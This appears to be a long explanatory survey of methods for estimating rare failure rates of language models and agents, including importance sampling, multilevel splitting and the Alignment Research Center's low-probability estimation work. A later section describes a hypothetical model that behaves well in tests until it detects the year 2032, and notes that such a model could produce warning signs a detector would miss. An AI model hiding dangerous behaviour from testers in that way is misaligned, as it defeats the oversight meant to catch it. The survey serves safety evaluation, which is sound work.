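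Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate when its proposal is aimed at too narrow a target. In one experiment, researchers built proposals to find very toxic stories, then used the same samples to estimate the probability of a wider range of toxic stories. Angell and colleagues' estimator was off by only 3% for the original target, but its estimates became 20%, 36% and finally 58% too low as the definition widened. A developer who changes the definition of a failure after the test should therefore build a new proposal. On the same wider definitions, most versions of Liu and colleagues' method were within about 3%. This method writes every token with the original model, but makes extra copies of promising partial answers and lowers their weights to compensate.

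### From one request to many

The estimates of Angell and colleagues each concern a single request. To forecast the worst of n new requests, they count the share F of tested requests whose elicitation probability is at or below some limit. If the new requests come from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is

1 − Fⁿ.

For example, if 1 in 1,000 tested requests has an elicitation probability above 10%, the chance that 5,000 new requests include at least one above 10% is 99.3%. Unlike the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues, this formula can't predict elicitation probabilities higher than that of the worst tested request. If no tested request exceeds 50%, then F is 1 and the formula gives zero chance that any of a billion new requests will. The formula predicted the held-out rewordings well, but for a much larger deployment, it is probably better to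 fit the straight line to the ten worst of these estimates, instead of to scores based on the probability of one fixed sentence.

A developer could also estimate the residual failure rate directly by drawing 10,000 real requests at random and having the less safe version answer each one once. Suppose it fails on 2% of them, and the 200 failures have an average weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The real model's estimated failure rate is then one in a million, or 1,000 failures in a billion requests. If the developer instead ran 10,000 tests on the real model and saw no failures, they could conclude only that it would probably fail fewer than 300,000 times in a billion requests.

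Angell and colleagues did not try this. They note that ordinary requests have a negligible chance of producing the behaviours they studied, and leave a test on realistic requests to future work. The approach can also miss failures that all come from one very rare format. A less safe version fails more often on the requests it receives, but it will probably never receive one in that format. Finding those requests requires a proposal that changes the inputs.

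### Learning which inputs fail

Before large language models became common, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) applied this approach to AI agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. A typical fully trained agent of the second kind fell about once in 110,000 attempts, and its whole training had taken only 300,000, so learning which starting positions made it fall would have required more attempts than the training itself.

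The researchers instead used data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. They trained a second network on these failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, tested the final agent mostly on those conditions, and reweighted the results. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 runs for the car instead of the 11,000 needed with random testing, and 15,000 for the body instead of 510,000. They checked these figures against millions of random runs.

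Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training was less reliable. For one of the five bodies, this method found no failures, though the body could still fall. The agent had apparently learned to handle those positions but not every similar one.

Uesato and colleagues also worked out how often to test inputs that fail only some of the time. Under the best proposal distribution, each input's sampling rate is proportional to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. An input that fails 1% of the time should therefore be tested a tenth as often as an equally common one that always fails.

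Kim and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to the inputs of language models. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by filling in blanks for names and numbers. The model answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong. Failures were concentrated in few versions. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

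The search starts by filling in the blanks at random. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in failed versions. The final proposal distribution always includes some of the original random mixture, which limits the weights. The reweighted results then estimate the failure rate over all versions.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with 16 votes per version. With eight votes on the same problem, the saving was less than threefold. Across 52 combinations of model, problem and number of votes, the median saving was about threefold, and only six exceeded tenfold. More votes usually helped because they removed random mistakes and left the versions that failed consistently. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the sample sizes that turned out to work best, which a developer wouldn't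 know beforehand.

The method has two limits that matter after a fix. First, it updates the proposal using only failures, so a round with no failures leaves the proposal unchanged. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for problems on which the models failed often enough to measure. Second, it requires the probability of each input. Kim and colleagues knew exactly how likely each version of a problem was because they had written the problems. Nobody knows the exact probability of a real user's request, so a developer would have to estimate it or use a set of recorded requests as the population. Parulekar and Liu report that even with known probabilities, importance sampling over inputs often finds no failing input when failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, and so estimates the failure rate as zero.

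### Moving towards failures in small steps

A proposal that directly targets the rarest answers may never find them. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a series of proposals, each more extreme than the last, to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would write text that was very hard to read.

Their program starts with an ordinary story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then randomly keeps or rejects the new version, and is more likely to keep it if the text is harder to read. Repeating this many times produces hard-to-read stories more often than ordinary sampling would. The researchers strengthened this preference over ten stages of 40,000 steps each, then combined the stories from all the stages with some ordinary samples and reweighted them to recover the original probabilities.

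Using the same number of tokens as about four million ordinary stories, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. But when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest events changed by almost their full value. They conclude that those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but may still change substantially.

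The run also revealed a failure that testers would be unlikely to look for. In some of the hardest stories, a character's name repeated one syllable dozens of times. The model gave this text a fairly high probability, although nothing like it appeared in the training data.

The method needs a score that rises gradually as the text approaches a failure. Readability provides one, but many safety failures are all-or-nothing. For example, an answer either contains a working password or doesn't, so the program can't rank harmless answers by how close they are to leaking it. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother substitute score in such cases. A poor substitute could lead the search towards one kind of failure and away from others.

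### The model before the fix as a proposal

A developer who has just fixed a model still has the less safe version from before the fix. That version seems like a good proposal because it fails often and in realistic ways. Dorman and colleagues describe safety training as pushing undesirable answers that used to be common into the tail of the distribution, and the old model still gives those answers often. The closest precedent is Uesato and colleagues' use of earlier agents, although those agents helped choose inputs rather than write answers. The argument that follows is reasoned from the formula and has not been tested.

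Suppose the old model fails on 1% of requests and the new one on one in a million. The developer has the old model answer 10,000 random requests and gets about 100 failures. Each failure's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the fix made every bad answer 10,000 times less likely, all the weights are 0.0001 and the estimate is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million answers for the same precision.

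The calculation works less well if the fix was uneven. Suppose 99% of the old failures became 10,000 times less likely, but the other 1% are as likely as before. The true residual rate is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the failures that the fix didn't affect. On average, the developer's 100 old failures would include one of those, but there is a 37% chance that they include none, and the estimate would then be one in a million, about 100 times too low. If one does appear, it has a weight of about 1. The failures with the largest weights are the ones that the fix left in place, so the developer should look at those first.

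The old model is a good proposal for estimating how much of the old problem remains, but a poor one for detecting new kinds of failure that the fix created. If training taught the model to hide dangerous information in poems, for example, the old model may almost never write such a poem, and the estimate will miss the problem. Such a failure is most likely when the developer trained against a grader that recognises dangerous information only when it is stated openly.

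It is safer to use several proposals, such as the old model, a copy of the new model with its refusals weakened, and the new model itself. If each supplies the same number of answers, the weight of an answer is its probability under the new model divided by its average probability under the proposals. The combined estimate misses a kind of failure only if all the proposals do. Estimating the rate separately from each proposal is also useful, because a large disagreement would suggest that at least one had missed some failures.

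### Access and danger

Outsiders usually can't use Angell and colleagues' method on a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's weights. Even if outsiders used their own proposal distribution, they would need the real model's probability for every token. Dorman and colleagues' method requires only the model's answers, provided the service lets a user restart an answer from the middle. The simplest version of Liu and colleagues' method also works without internal access, though less accurately.

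The developer has the necessary access but still has to calculate the probabilities under the settings real users get. Many services exclude the least likely tokens before choosing the next one. An answer that needs an excluded token can't occur in deployment, so counting it would make the estimate too high.

Importance sampling is harder to use on agents. Angell and colleagues extend their formula to conversations by multiplying the weights of successive answers, with a second model playing the user, but they didn't test this. The weights vary more with every answer, so one or two runs could end up with nearly all the weight when a task takes an agent thousands of tokens. Letting the original model take over early would help, but only if the failure depends on something near the beginning.

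Importance sampling also requires producing failures on purpose. A plain test of a model that fails once in 100,000 answers usually produces no harmful text, while the worked example produces 200 harmful answers from 1,000 draws. If the behaviour is giving instructions for a weapon, some of those answers could be dangerous. Anyone who stole the less safe copy would also have a model that helps with such requests. An agent made more likely to delete files or attack other computers could do so during the test.

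A developer can reduce these risks by running the test on an isolated system and deleting the answers after grading them. When testing agents, the developer can also replace real tools with simulated ones. For the most dangerous information, it may be better to measure a harmless substitute, such as how often the model reveals a made-up secret it has learned to protect. This gives the failure rate only for the substitute, so the developer needs separate evidence that the dangerous behaviour is no more common.

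## Can a rate be estimated without finding a failing input?

Importance sampling estimates the rate as zero if no proposal produces the failure. Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wanted methods that would still give a useful estimate in that case.

Low-probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a model behaves in a certain way when the behavior is too rare to turn up in a random sample. The tester has the model, an exactly specified distribution of inputs, and a yes-or-no property of the model's output. A probability of one in a billion can matter because the inputs that trigger the failure may become much more common after release.

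Wu and Hilton show with an example that a rate can be estimated even when searching for a failing input is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. The hash is a string of bits computed in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, so if it has 256 bits, no search will find an input that produces one particular string. The probability of that string is still easy to estimate, because a good hash function spreads its outputs almost evenly. A random input therefore produces any given string with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷. This estimate comes from knowing how the function works and doesn't require an input that produces the string.

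### Two methods that search and two that extrapolate

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, a small language model reads a short text, gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and always picks the token with the highest score. Picking one particular token, the target, counts as a failure.

Two of the four methods search for inputs that make the model output the target token, then reweight the results as in ordinary importance sampling. One treats each position separately and makes the tokens that would raise the target's logit more likely. The other starts from a whole text and changes it repeatedly, tending to keep changes that raise the target's logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise it only together.

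The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal numbers. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each input. It fits a bell curve to these differences and calculates how much of the curve lies above zero, where the target would have the highest logit. If the average difference is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations away, and the estimate is about 3 in 10 million. This estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape far from any data. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the estimate would be almost ten times as high.

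Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses more of the model. It works with the final activation, the list of numbers from which the model computes all the logits just before picking a token. The method splits each input's activation into two parts. The first lies along one chosen direction, roughly the direction in which the shortest step from the average activation gives the target the highest logit. The second is everything else. The method then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input.

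In a simplified example with three inputs, each part is a single number, and the target wins if the two parts add up to at least 10.

| | Second part from input 1: 3 | Second part from input 2: 1 | Second part from input 3: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part from input 1: 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| First part from input 2: 6 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| First part from input 3: 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The real inputs are on the diagonal, with totals of 5, 7 and 6, so the target never won. One of the nine combinations reaches 10, so the estimate is 1/9. With n inputs there are n² combinations. For 65,536 inputs that is about 4.3 billion, so the method can estimate probabilities far below one in 65,536. The program doesn't have to check each combination, because the first part varies along a single line and sorting its values makes the successful pairs quick to count.

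The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent. Suppose each part is large enough on one input in 10,000, and the target wins only when both are large enough. The method would estimate that this happens on one input in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent. But the true probability is one in 10,000 if the same inputs make both parts large enough, and zero if a large first part always comes with a small second part.

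Wu and Hilton try to reduce this problem by first rescaling the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, a step called whitening. But uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². A lack of correlation guarantees independence only for special distributions, such as a joint bell curve. Parulekar and Liu point out that language model activations have far more extreme values than a bell curve would.

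### Search wins the first contest

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits. In each, the tokens were drawn independently, so the probability of any input was known exactly. For each distribution they chose target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

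Each method had a computing budget equivalent to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. The researchers found the "true" probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. With the smaller budget, plain sampling would miss a target of probability 10⁻⁵ about half the time and one of probability 10⁻⁹ almost always. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times on average in the larger runs, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%.

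Both extrapolation methods did better than plain sampling but worse than the search methods. This was disappointing for researchers who wanted to avoid search, but the models were small enough, and the inputs short enough, for search to work fairly well. Wu and Hilton still argue for new methods, because no search could find a failure that behaves like the hash.

### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

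The ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. An ordinary squared error would be useless here, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It penalises an estimate that is too low much more than one that is too high by the same factor, and it is infinite if the estimate is zero.

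The search methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with

a × xᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c to give the lowest loss on the other target tokens in the same distribution. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number.

Parulekar and Liu object that this adjustment needs the true probabilities, and a developer who had those would not need an estimate. The objection seems right, and it affects the ranking because the adjustment helps most with the mistake that search methods make most often. A developer could instead choose a, b and c using more common behaviours, whose rates plain sampling can measure. That would assume that a method makes the same kind of error at one in 1,000 as at one in a billion, but a search that finds the more common behaviour may not find the rarer one.

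Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. It adds up a penalty at every probability t between the true value and the estimate. The penalty is the distance from t to the true value, divided by

(t + ε)^α.

The small number ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more the score penalizes an estimate that is too low than one that is too high. At α = 2, with ε set to zero, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, it penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally. A further weight makes a tenfold error count about the same for a common event as for a rare one.

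| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Loss at α = 1.5, ignoring ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 16 |

With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gets a penalty of about 30 when the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 when it is one in 100,000. The difference is reasonable because missing the more common event is the worse mistake. The score still depends on the true probabilities, but they are no longer used to improve the estimates before scoring.

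### A rare event as a chain of common ones

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which physicists use to simulate rare events. Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly common. If reaching level 3 requires passing levels 1 and 2, then

P(level 3) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2).

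In this version, the level is a value of the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The target has the highest logit once this difference reaches zero. The program starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets the first level so that 40% of them are above it. It discards the other 60% and copies the rest until there are 2,000 again. It then makes random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it back below the level. Next, it sets a higher level that 40% of the new set exceed, and it repeats the process until the level reaches zero.

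| Levels passed | Estimated probability of getting that far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.000001 |

If the target starts to win at the fifteenth level, its estimated probability is 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million. If the copies move far enough to count as independent, each factor has a standard error of about 3%, and the product of all 15 has a standard error of about 11%. Plain sampling would need more than 80 million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting needs about 27 million moves, but each move repeats only the model's last step, which takes much less computation than running the whole model.

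Consistent errors distort the estimate more than random ones because they compound. If every factor is 10% too high, the product of 15 factors is about four times too high.

Webb and colleagues had already applied splitting to neural networks in 2018. They used image classifiers, where a program can move towards a failure by slightly changing the brightness of pixels. Text is harder to search this way because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by changing the activations, which are ordinary numbers, instead of the text.

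This creates two new sources of error. First, the program needs a model of which activations are plausible, so the researchers fitted a distribution to 65,536 real ones. They chose one with heavier tails than a bell curve, which reduced the typical loss about fivefold in tuning. But the distribution treats each rescaled component as independent, much as Quadratic Logit Decomposition treats its two parts, and it may be wrong in the region that matters. Second, the program may reach activations that no text can produce, and any failures it finds there still count towards the estimate.

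### Which method is best?

Without Wu and Hilton's adjustment, the search methods did badly. On hexadecimal text with the one-layer model, their losses at α = 1.5 were 118 and 539, compared with 53 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 35 for splitting. Part of the change is due to a bug that Parulekar and Liu found in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which had made the method look worse than it was.

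Splitting was not always the best method either. On the same kind of text with the two-layer model, its loss was 273, about four times that of Quadratic Logit Decomposition and twice that of the better search method. Parulekar and Liu traced splitting's worst underestimates on hexadecimal text to the fitted distribution. Averaged over all eight input distributions at α = 1.5, splitting performed best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer model.

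When the score penalised underestimates more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition overtook splitting because it usually overestimated the rate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low.

For example, suppose method A's estimates are always ten times too high, while method B's are exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half. B is better at α = 1.5, with an average loss of 1.5 compared with A's 3.0, but A is better under the Itakura–Saito loss, with 1.4 compared with B's 3.4.

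The right choice therefore depends on how the developer will use the estimate. If they are deciding whether to release a model that might help somebody make a weapon, an estimate that is too low could be disastrous, while one that is too high causes a delay. If they are deciding which of 500 minor faults engineers should look at first, estimates that are too high waste the engineers' time. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 for the first kind of decision and about 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods.

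However, a developer shouldn't treat the upward bias of Quadratic Logit Decomposition as a safety margin. The bias comes from a false assumption that the two parts are independent, which happened to raise the estimates in these tests. In a model where the same inputs make both parts large, that assumption would make the estimate too low.

### Estimating from the weights alone

All of these methods still begin by running the model on sample inputs. The Alignment Research Center has since worked on calculating the probability from a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

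The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of this programme, gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose an output counts as a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. Real networks will have more complicated structure, and the Center doesn't expect people to understand it. The explanation of that structure could be as large as the network itself, written in a formal language for another program to use.

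The first full results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with randomly chosen weights. Its method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method describes the inputs by their averages, variances, correlations and more complex relationships of the same kind, then calculates how each layer changes these quantities, up to the output.

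For rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a typical error below 30% at probabilities around 2 in a million, where plain sampling would almost always return zero. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million. They also proved that the method needs less computation than sampling to estimate the average output of wide enough networks of a fixed depth, though the proof covers a simpler kind of network than the one in this experiment.

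These guarantees don't apply to trained networks, which are the only ones a developer wants to test. Training selects weights for a purpose, so treating them as random can give a very wrong answer. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, but they leave this to future work. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

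### A model that waits

Estimating a failure rate without finding a failing input matters because a model could behave well in every test and badly later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would miss this failure, as they would any failure that depends on an input they don't include.

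In its 2024 essay on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center proposes testing such a model on a deliberately broad distribution of inputs. Normally, a team of testers, or an AI system working for them, uses some process to generate many inputs and checks whether any of them causes a catastrophe. The essay proposes estimating the probability that the process would ever generate such an input, even if it never has. The testers can widen the distribution by adding random noise to the training inputs or by having other models rewrite them.

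A rough estimate can be enough to distinguish a harmless model from one that would cause a catastrophe under the right conditions. Catastrophic actions, such as designing a doomsday device, are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident. Suppose a dangerous model would take such an action if it concluded that the year was 2032, and one input in a billion from the broad distribution leads it to that conclusion by mistake. Its catastrophe rate is then about 10⁻⁹, while a harmless model's might be 10⁻³⁰. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still distinguish the two.

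The developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure, while the testers adjust the input distribution to raise it. Ordinary adversarial training does the same with individual inputs that cause failures, but this version could make a failure less likely even if nobody has seen it.

The first difficulty the essay raises is deciding what counts as a catastrophe. The method needs a detector, probably a weaker but trusted model, with at least some chance of recognising each catastrophic action. If the model under test can take a catastrophic action that the detector can never recognise, the estimate leaves that action out. As with any grader, false alarms could hide a much lower true rate. The method is also needed only if the detector is too expensive to run on every real answer, since otherwise the developer could use it to block catastrophic answers.

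The next assumption is independence. The essay gives the example of a hypothetical detector that responds only when 20 warning signs are all present. If each sign occurs on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. But a model that deliberately plans a catastrophe on one input in a billion could produce all 20 signs together. The true probability would then be at least 10⁻⁹, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of at least 10³¹ in the case the method is meant to catch. A useful method would have to account for one plan causing all the signs.

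Describing a network one layer at a time can lose this kind of connection. In the essay's example, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on the answer. The second layer computes the same function and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that can't follow the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 50%.

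A broad distribution may also leave out the input that matters. For example, a model might fail only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that somebody may solve one day. If the testers can't produce the solution, their distribution may give it almost no weight, and even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on that distribution would be reassuringly low. Random text would include every possible trigger of a given length, but with probabilities so small that they bear little relation to real use.

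Computer scientists have good reason to think that no efficient method can estimate such probabilities accurately for every possible network. The Alignment Research Center hopes for a weaker result, a method that also uses information about how the network was trained. Training produced the weights that make the model misbehave only when it has an opportunity, so a program that followed training step by step might be able to determine how those weights arose. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a trained language model.

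### From one token to a long task

The experiments still differ greatly from tests of a modern AI agent. Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, tested transformers with at most four layers, on strings of independently drawn tokens, unlike real requests. Most harmful answers also can't be recognised from one token.

Estimating the rate is much harder for whole answers. Liu and colleagues apply splitting to partial answers. Their method decides which partial answers to treat alike by using the model's internal activations early in the answer and a toxicity score later. For the toxic story that the very small model writes about once in 100,000 attempts, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that used the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because a story's ending is hard to predict from its first few words.

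On Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach had average errors of 14% to 26% on three categories of harmful request. Those failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, which plain sampling can measure fairly easily. The experiment shows that splitting can run on a model of realistic size, but it provides no evidence about failures as rare as one in a million.

Estimating the rate would be harder still for agents. Splitting could in principle copy a half-finished task and continue it several times, but only if the developer can save and restore everything the agent has touched. The program would also need a score that shows whether a half-finished task is heading towards a failure. If an agent behaves normally until it deletes the files, its actions may give no warning, and the developer would have to find one in its activations.
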